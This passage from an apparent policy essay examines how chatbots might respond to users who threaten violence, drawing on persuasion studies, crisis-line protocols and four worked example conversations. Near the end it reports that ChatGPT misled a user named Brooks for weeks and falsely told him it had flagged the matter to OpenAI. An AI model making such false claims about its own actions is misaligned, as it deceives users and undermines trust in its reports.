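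*DeEscalWild* (Hasan, Charu and colleagues, 2026) is less relevant to this question than it sounds, because its models play the civilian so that officers can practise with them. To build the benchmark, the researchers collected about 5,000 videos of police encounters from YouTube, TikTok and Facebook and kept 1,500 that showed real tension. The transcripts average 18 minutes. A small model trained on them imitated civilians better than Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

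The transcripts are far more realistic than most such material, with people who swear, interrupt and refuse to cooperate. Someone could use them to train a model to play the officer, but it would learn what officers say on camera rather than what works. Hasan and colleagues also restrict models built on the data to controlled training exercises. A better use would be to test whether a chatbot can calm the simulated civilians, though this still wouldn't be a real crisis.

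None of these tests shows that a model has prevented violence, and a test that did would need to be very large. If one in 1,000 users who make a threat went on to attack somebody, and a better reply halved that number, a company would need about 47,000 such users in each of two groups to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. A firm with hundreds of millions of users could probably find that many, but it would have much more trouble learning what they did afterwards, because companies never hear about most assaults and many are never reported to the police.

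In the meantime, a company could run a more modest test by trying two sensible replies with real users who make low-level threats. It could compare how many users keep talking after each reply, accept a crisis line's number, or return with a worse threat the following week.

### Whether a persuasive model could talk someone down

Unlike the tests of de-escalation, persuasion research uses real people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 conversations. On British policy questions, the models moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale, and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

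The models could also change what people did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

The models' advantage came from the number of facts they gave, which doesn't show that they could persuade a furious man to stay at home. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters, and appeared almost at once. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. A negotiator would tell the model to stop talking, because a furious man won't read 300 words about sentencing for murder.

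The study also offers no particular evidence that listening helps. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, values or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But changing views on policy is a poor guide to crisis negotiation, because people don't need to calm down before reconsidering a policy, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested.

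The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. That would hardly matter with someone who is dangerous for only one night, but it would matter a good deal with someone who has been planning for weeks and will still have the grievance months later.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under conditions more like everyday use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. They point out that chatbots can't force users into such a conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably exaggerate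 how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power that models show in studies hasn't appeared in the real world at all. The prospects are a little better with a user who threatens violence, because he raised the subject himself and the model doesn't have to steer him towards it. The results suggest that the model should talk about the threat openly instead of slipping in hints against violence between other topics. They also suggest that it will fail with people who don't want the conversation, and those people can leave.

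Facts are also unlikely to dissolve a delusion like Soelberg's. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by roughly 9 to 14 points, depending on the AI's approach. But psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence. A more realistic aim for the model with such a user is to avoid strengthening the belief while someone qualified gets involved.

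### Whether to tell the user who may read the chat

Police negotiators may bluff, within limits, but the person they are talking to knows they work for the police. A chatbot also has to decide whether to tell the person that staff may review the conversation and that the company may report it.

The argument against warning the user that he may be reported is that he might stop mentioning the gun, close the app or move to a product that nobody monitors. If he expects the police, he may leave before they arrive or wait for them with the gun. A warning in the middle of a crisis can also sound like a threat, however gently the model puts it. And the model usually doesn't know whether anyone is reading the conversation, so it might frighten him about a report that nobody will make.

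Some evidence suggests that openness weakens a chatbot's influence. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) examined 60 British policy questions, selected because AI had been especially persuasive on them. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by at least 2 points on every question. A simple label made little difference.

By contrast, *Just the Facts* found that telling people the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect on their belief in conspiracy theories. But the estimate is imprecise enough that the effect could have shrunk by about 6 points, so the two findings may not conflict. Both concern the chatbot's motives, and neither study told people that someone might read the chat and call the police, which is much more alarming to hear.

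One argument for telling him who is listening is that he could go to jail. The analyst, the farmer and the Lee County woman all faced criminal proceedings after typing to a chatbot, and someone facing that risk has a strong claim to know before he confides. Another argument is that hiding it would mislead many people who have done nothing wrong, such as those with unwanted thoughts or a bad marriage, in order to keep a few dangerous ones talking.

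The strength of these arguments depends on whether the model lies, stays silent or volunteers a warning. A model should never say that a chat is private when staff can read it, and it should answer truthfully if the user asks. It also shouldn't falsely claim that the police are on their way. The objections to openness are strongest against an unprompted warning in the middle of a crisis. A company can avoid most of them by telling people much earlier, in plain words on the screen where they type, that staff can read their chats. Some users will then hold back, but they will be making an informed choice.

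## What to say and when to bring in help: four conversations worked through

Nobody has tested a script for chatbots to use with people who threaten violence. The most relevant experience comes from hospital staff, who calm furious patients every day, and crisis-line counsellors, who sometimes hear threats from callers they can't see.

### Calming agitated patients

The best-known hospital guidance comes from Project BETA, a 2012 effort by American emergency psychiatrists. *Verbal De-escalation of the Agitated Patient*, by Richmond, Berlin and colleagues, describes its method as a loop in which the clinician listens, finds something in the patient's position to agree with, and then states what the patient should do, such as sit down. The clinician may need to repeat the loop a dozen times before the patient takes this in, but each round lasts less than a minute.

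Richmond and colleagues suggest three honest ways to agree. The clinician can agree with a fact (the nurse really has missed the vein three times), with a principle (everyone deserves respect), or with the odds (other people would probably be upset too). Agreeing with a principle is especially useful for a chatbot, because it can agree that nobody should be humiliated in front of colleagues without judging a manager it knows only from the user's account.

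Clinicians should also use short sentences, ask what the patient wants even if they can't provide it, offer choices, and state limits as plain facts rather than threats. All of this works in text. Repetition is harder, because a user who sees the same sentence six times will think the program is broken. The model should instead repeat its request in different words.

Richmond and colleagues found few studies and relied largely on their own consensus. The evidence is still limited. For *Verbal de-escalation techniques for the prevention and management of workplace violence* (2026), Seiyad, Nimako and colleagues screened more than 9,000 records and found 36 relevant studies. Training often made staff more confident, but its effect on violence was less clear. Hospitals that reported larger falls in violence had usually made other changes too, such as how teams responded to incidents.

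Seiyad and colleagues found no sign that calming talk does harm when staff use it properly. But they warn that aggressive limit-setting can make a patient worse, and that words alone may be unsafe when someone has a weapon. They also cite hospital reports in which people denied or justified their behaviour and had no medical impairment. Many of those incidents needed security staff or another formal response, so talking probably works better with people who are distressed than with people who are convinced that violence is justified.

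### How crisis lines handle threats to others

Crisis lines hear far more about suicide than about killing others. In *Everybody Hurts 2020* (2020), the American service Crisis Text Line reported that texters mentioned suicidal thoughts in 28 per cent of conversations. They mentioned homicidal thoughts only two or three times a week, mostly about a school shooting or killing a partner. In both situations, counsellors asked whether the person had a plan, a method and a time in mind.

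The 988 crisis line in the United States advises counsellors to call emergency services only when harm to the caller or someone else is imminent or under way and the counsellor and caller can't agree on a less invasive plan. 988 Lifeline reports that counsellors do so in less than 2 per cent of calls, with the caller's consent in over half of those.

988's detailed rules cover suicide. Its former director, Draper, points out in *Developing Crisis Service Tools For Preventing Harm to Others* that 988 has no national standard for assessing the risk of violence. Draper and colleagues have since adapted the four parts of 988's suicide assessment for threats to others. Counsellors ask about the person's desire to harm, intent, capability and "buffers", or reasons for not acting.

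NAMI's *Threat Assessment Job Aid* (2023) is the most usable document for a chatbot company. NAMI, an American mental health charity, wrote it for helpline staff who aren't trained crisis counsellors. Staff ask in turn about thoughts of harm, a plan, intent, and access to the means or the target, then sort callers into three levels.

| Risk | What the caller has disclosed | What the helpline does |
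| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Some thoughts of harm, but no plan or intent | Listens, suggests support, and mentions 988 at the end |
| Moderate | A specific plan against a known target, but no intent or means to act soon | Transfers the caller to 988 and stays until a counsellor answers |
| High | A high risk of imminent serious violence against a specific victim | Collects names, places and times while staff direct the next steps |

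Staff alert a colleague as soon as they suspect a threat, before they ask the first question. An AI company could copy this by flagging a chat while the model is still finding out what the user means.

British helplines differ on when they will break confidentiality. Samaritans will act to protect a third person from serious physical harm if they have enough identifying information. CALM's *Helpline confidentiality policy* makes narrower exceptions, for planned terrorism and for serious harm that a caller has already done to someone. So if a British user confides a threat to a helpline, what happens next may depend on which number the chatbot gave.

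### Services for people afraid of harming someone

988 takes calls from people who are afraid of what they might do to someone else. NAMI's *988 FAQs* (2023) define a crisis as a situation in which symptoms put a person at risk of hurting themselves or others. The Respect Phoneline in Britain and the Men's Referral Service in Australia specialise in talking to people who are worried about their own violence towards a partner. A chatbot should offer such a line by name where one exists, because a man who is afraid he'll hit his wife may not think a suicide line is for him.

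OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, to direct users to crisis support. Its network has 1,600 helplines in 180 countries for people at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), ThroughLine is also developing a service for users who show signs of violent extremism. The service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to services staffed by people. ThroughLine was discussing guidance with the Christchurch Call, an anti-extremism initiative that began after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand.

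In April 2026 the tool was in testing and had no release date, and ThroughLine had not decided whether it would ever alert the authorities. By early December there was no public sign of a launch. Even after it launches, it may do little for most people who threaten violence, because relationships and jobs cause far more grievances than ideology does.

### Anger at a manager, with no plan

In the first invented conversation, a man writes late in the evening, "My manager tore into me in front of the whole team again. I could kill him." The model might reply, "That sounds humiliating. Nobody should be treated like that in front of their colleagues. What happened?"

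This reply agrees in principle, as Richmond and colleagues advise. They describe one type of angry patient who has been cheated or humiliated and mainly wants to be heard. The reply doesn't mention killing or a crisis line, because almost everyone who writes this sentence is only angry.

The chatbot can wait a message or two before asking directly, "When you said you could kill him, was that just how angry you are, or have you thought about really hurting him?" *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (988 Lifeline, 2024) recommends asking about suicide within the first five to seven messages of a text conversation, which is a sensible limit here too. 988 counsellors ask everyone, but a chatbot can skip the question if the man has already cheered up and wants help with his CV.

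The wording makes it easy for him to deny having a plan, and an assessor might object to that. But a man with a plan could also deny it if asked more bluntly, and a blunter question would make a tired man with no plan feel like a suspect.

The model has little to refuse. It can help him write a complaint to the personnel department, but it shouldn't help him find out where the manager lives, even if he says he only wants to talk.

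The most likely bad reply is a short lecture, such as "Violence is never acceptable. If you are having thoughts of harming others, please call 988." He already knows violence is wrong, and the reply discourages him from mentioning his anger again. NAMI's staff do mention 988 to low-risk callers, but they do so at the end of the conversation, in case the caller ever feels an urge to act.

The model has no reason to hand this conversation over unless his answer suggests a greater risk of violence. If he says he has thought about waiting for the manager after work, he has the beginnings of a plan against a known person, so the model should offer 988 and a reviewer should read the chat.

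### Outside a former partner's home with a gun

A man writes that he's parked outside his ex-girlfriend's house with his gun and that she isn't going to do this to him. The model should start with a request: "I'm glad you told me. Please leave the gun alone and drive away from her house now. Write to me when you've parked somewhere else."

Negotiators normally listen for much longer before asking for anything. But police haven't contained this man, and he could reach her door in seconds. The Dutch bridge experiment also suggests that asking early does little damage to rapport. Driving away would protect her even if he stays angry.

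The model asks him to leave the gun alone because he would have to pick it up to put it away. Once he is somewhere else, the model can suggest that he lock the gun in the boot and give someone the keys. If he has been drinking, he should lock the gun in the car and walk away from the house instead.

If he doesn't leave, the model should next ask, "Are you thinking of hurting her, or yourself?" The question covers suicide, which NAMI lists among the risk factors for violence. The model shouldn't ask whether she's at home, because he might get out of the car to check. Nightline Association's *Risk of Imminent Harm to Others Policy*, written for British student helplines, does have volunteers ask whether the caller is with the person they intend to harm, but that makes sense on the phone, when the volunteer doesn't know where the caller is.

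The model should then urge him to call 911 and suggest he tell the dispatcher where he is, that there is a gun in the car, and that he wants help. People in his position sometimes agree to see the police. Draper describes a young man who phoned the Lifeline in 2006 and said he planned to shoot up his school and kill himself. The counsellor listened, and the young man agreed to a police visit, where officers found a store of guns and ammunition. This is only one case, and Draper may remember it because it ended well.

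The model should refuse to help with anything that brings him closer to her, including a message asking her to come outside. "I won't help you contact her tonight" is enough, because a longer explanation would give him something to argue with.

Several tempting replies would be dangerous:

- "Put the gun away or I'll call the police" is an empty ultimatum.
- "You have every right to be furious after what she did" takes his side against her.
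- A crisis line number on its own leaves him sitting outside her house, and the call may fail. According to Draper, the man who attacked a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, in 2012 said that he had phoned a crisis line from outside, and the call disconnected.

This conversation needs a human reviewer from the first message. The company shouldn't wait for him to answer the question about hurting her, because she is in danger now and only the police can reach her in time.

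### Five weeks of fixation and a harmless question

For five weeks, a user has come back most nights to talk about one school shooter. He has called the shooter the only honest person in that school. Tonight he asks for the date of his old school's open day.

Many former pupils might ask this, and the school's website has the answer. The question is worrying only because of the previous five weeks of conversation, so the model needs some record of those conversations, such as OpenAI's safety summaries. It could reply, "You've written about him most nights this month, so I'm not going to help with a visit to your old school. What keeps bringing you back to him?"

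Refusing won't keep the date secret, but it shows him that the model has connected the two subjects. If the model claimed not to know the date, it would be lying and would lose the chance to ask about the connection.

He may have an innocent reason for his interest. He could be making a podcast, or he could have survived a shooting and be unable to stop reading about them. So the model first asks what brings him back to the subject. If his answer doesn't settle the matter, the model should ask directly, "Have you thought about doing something like what he did?" If he says he has, the model should ask whether he has taken any steps towards it.

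Models may handle this kind of conversation badly. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports on a study by the research group Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in mental health crises. Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. Models that miss the despair behind such a request may also fail to connect a mention of a school open day with a possible shooting.

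The Christchurch Call Foundation has tested 11 chatbots on a similar problem. For *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice, an adviser at the foundation, about the test. In some of the conversations the user seeks information, and the test checks whether the chatbot detects the risk and holds back. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the test checks whether the chatbot makes it worse. The user with the open day does both. Rice said the human judges disagreed about what counted as a failure, so the majority decided for each conversation.

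The worst response here would be to agree that it makes sense for him to see himself in the attacker, because that would support an identification that assessors treat as a warning sign. But if the model gave him an outraged lecture about the victims, he would probably learn only that the subject still shocks people.

A reviewer should read this chat the same night, although it contains no imminent threat. Under a useful Nightline Association rule, volunteers report even hypothetical threats to the organisation that runs their helpline, but call the police only when a threat is imminent. However, the association classes a written plan to harm someone as only a "possible" threat, and an assessor would take such a plan much more seriously.

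OpenAI's new rule on fixation might lead ChatGPT to end this conversation. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters that when an AI shuts down a conversation about a crisis, "no one knows that happened". A reviewer may know, but the main danger is that no one will. *Responding to Abusive Behavior During 988 Conversations* allows crisis centres to route abusive callers to a recorded message only after assessing that they are not at risk. A company should likewise have someone assess this user before it cuts him off.

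### A threat, then "only joking"

A teenager writes that she's going to stab a girl on her team at practice tomorrow, then adds that she's joking. The model could answer, "OK. It sounds like something happened between you two, though. What did she do?"

The reply stays on the subject without calling her a liar. A school using Cornell's guidelines would want to know whether there was a real quarrel and whether it was over. The model can ask her directly, "Is any part of you thinking about hurting her tomorrow?" If the answer is unclear, it can ask whether she has taken any steps toward it. Most teenagers will be embarrassed or amused and will explain what they meant.

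The model should stay cautious despite the joke. If she then asks for anything that would help her carry out the threat, the model should say, "I can't help with that after what you said about tomorrow." Anthropic's constitution has much the same rule for a user who claims to have been joking about killing their sister.

One poor reply is to laugh along and change the subject. Another is "I have reported this conversation to our safety team", which the model may have made up. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* describes how ChatGPT misled a user named Brooks for weeks about a mathematical discovery. When he realised this, ChatGPT repeatedly told him it had flagged the matter to OpenAI, but the company confirmed that ChatGPT cannot do this. A teenager who believed such a claim could spend the night waiting for the police, and if they found out it was false,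 they would have little reason to believe the model again.

This chat usually needs no handover. A reviewer should look at it if she repeats the threat, mentions having a knife with her, or asks a question that fits the threat. If the danger still isn't clear, a parent may be more useful than a police officer, because a parent can look in her sports bag and casually ask about the other girl.

### The steps of handing over

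The four conversations call for different combinations of five steps.

| Step | Who can take it | What goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urge distance from the target and the weapon | The model asks, and the user has to move | The model can't check whether he has moved |
| Offer a human | The model gives a number or link, or the user's trusted contact gets a notice | He may not call, or may have no trusted contact |
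| Urge an emergency call | The user or someone with him makes it | He may fear arrest, and the chatbot can't dial for him |
| Pass the chat to company review | A classifier flags it and a reviewer reads it | The queue is long, or the classifier misses it |
| Refer to the police | Company staff | They may not know where he is, or may call too late |

The steps don't always come in this order. When the man writes from outside his ex-girlfriend's house, the model urges him to leave while the classifier flags his first message, and reviewers should call the police without waiting to see whether he phones 988.

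Chatbots could improve most easily by offering to connect users with a human. They are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help, according to research that Nix (2026) describes in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*. Someone in crisis may also struggle to set up OpenAI's trusted contact feature, as Chatterjee (2026) notes in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*. The feature is for people at risk of suicide, so a man who is angry with his ex-girlfriend may never think of it.

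NAMI's helpline does this much better. Its staff stay on the line until a 988 counsellor answers, then pass on what the caller has told them. In a text chat, they send a link and keep chatting until the person confirms that a counsellor has replied. A chatbot could do much of this today by showing the link, offering to write a short summary for the user to paste in, and staying until the counsellor replies.

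A former dispatcher writing for Police1 suggests going further and having the product itself connect the user to a live counsellor and send a summary. The counsellor would decide whether to keep talking, involve a mobile crisis team or call 911. The proposal was for suicidal users, but it may be even more useful for threats, because it puts a trained person between the chatbot and the police. The counsellors would need training in handling threats of violence as well as suicide. The former dispatcher also suggests a one-tap 911 button, and prompts that help the user confirm an address before speaking to the 911 operator.

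If the user won't call for help, someone has to find him. NAMI advises its staff to learn a high-risk caller's location indirectly, such as by asking where he likes to get coffee or offering to look up nearby therapists. This may save a life, but a chatbot that did it to millions of people would make them all wary of ordinary questions. It should raise the subject openly: "I can't send anyone to you. 911 can, if you tell them where you are."

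AI companies should also copy what crisis lines do after they call for help. The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires a centre that calls emergency services to try to confirm that help reached the person. A supervisor then reviews the decision to call, ideally within 72 hours. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly described a similar check. Without one, a company might never learn that officers went to an old address.

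### Whether to keep talking while help is on its way

Crisis lines generally stay with the caller. According to Nightline Association's *Suicide calls*, helplines that limit the length of calls often make an exception for suicidal callers. *Reducing physical assaults on residents through implementation of project BETA* describes an emergency department that taught its junior doctors to consider calming talk first and also to call for help early.

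A model should also keep replying, as the man outside the house shows. If it stops, he is alone with the gun, and the reviewer no longer learns whether he has driven off.

He is still parked outside her house while he types, and a model that draws out the whole story of the break-up could keep him there. The model should therefore acknowledge what he says and ask him again to drive away in nearly every message.

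If he sounds calmer but gives no sign of having left, the reviewer should still call the police.

The hardest objection is that the model would be keeping him occupied until the police arrive, without telling him they are coming. Helplines generally ask for consent before calling emergency services, or at least inform the caller. But QUB Nightline's *Confidentiality Policy* recognises that telling a caller may be inappropriate if it could lead to harm. A man with a gun outside his ex-girlfriend's house fits that exception. The company can call the police without telling him, as long as the model doesn't claim that nobody is coming.

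On balance, the model should keep talking until a person takes over. The main exception is that it can stop talking with a user who only wants to rehearse the violence, once a reviewer is reading and can act. For everyone else, the company should let the reviewer join the chat or send the model instructions. If it is safe to tell the man that officers are on their way, the model can then ask him to leave the gun in the car, step away from the car and keep his hands where the officers can see them.
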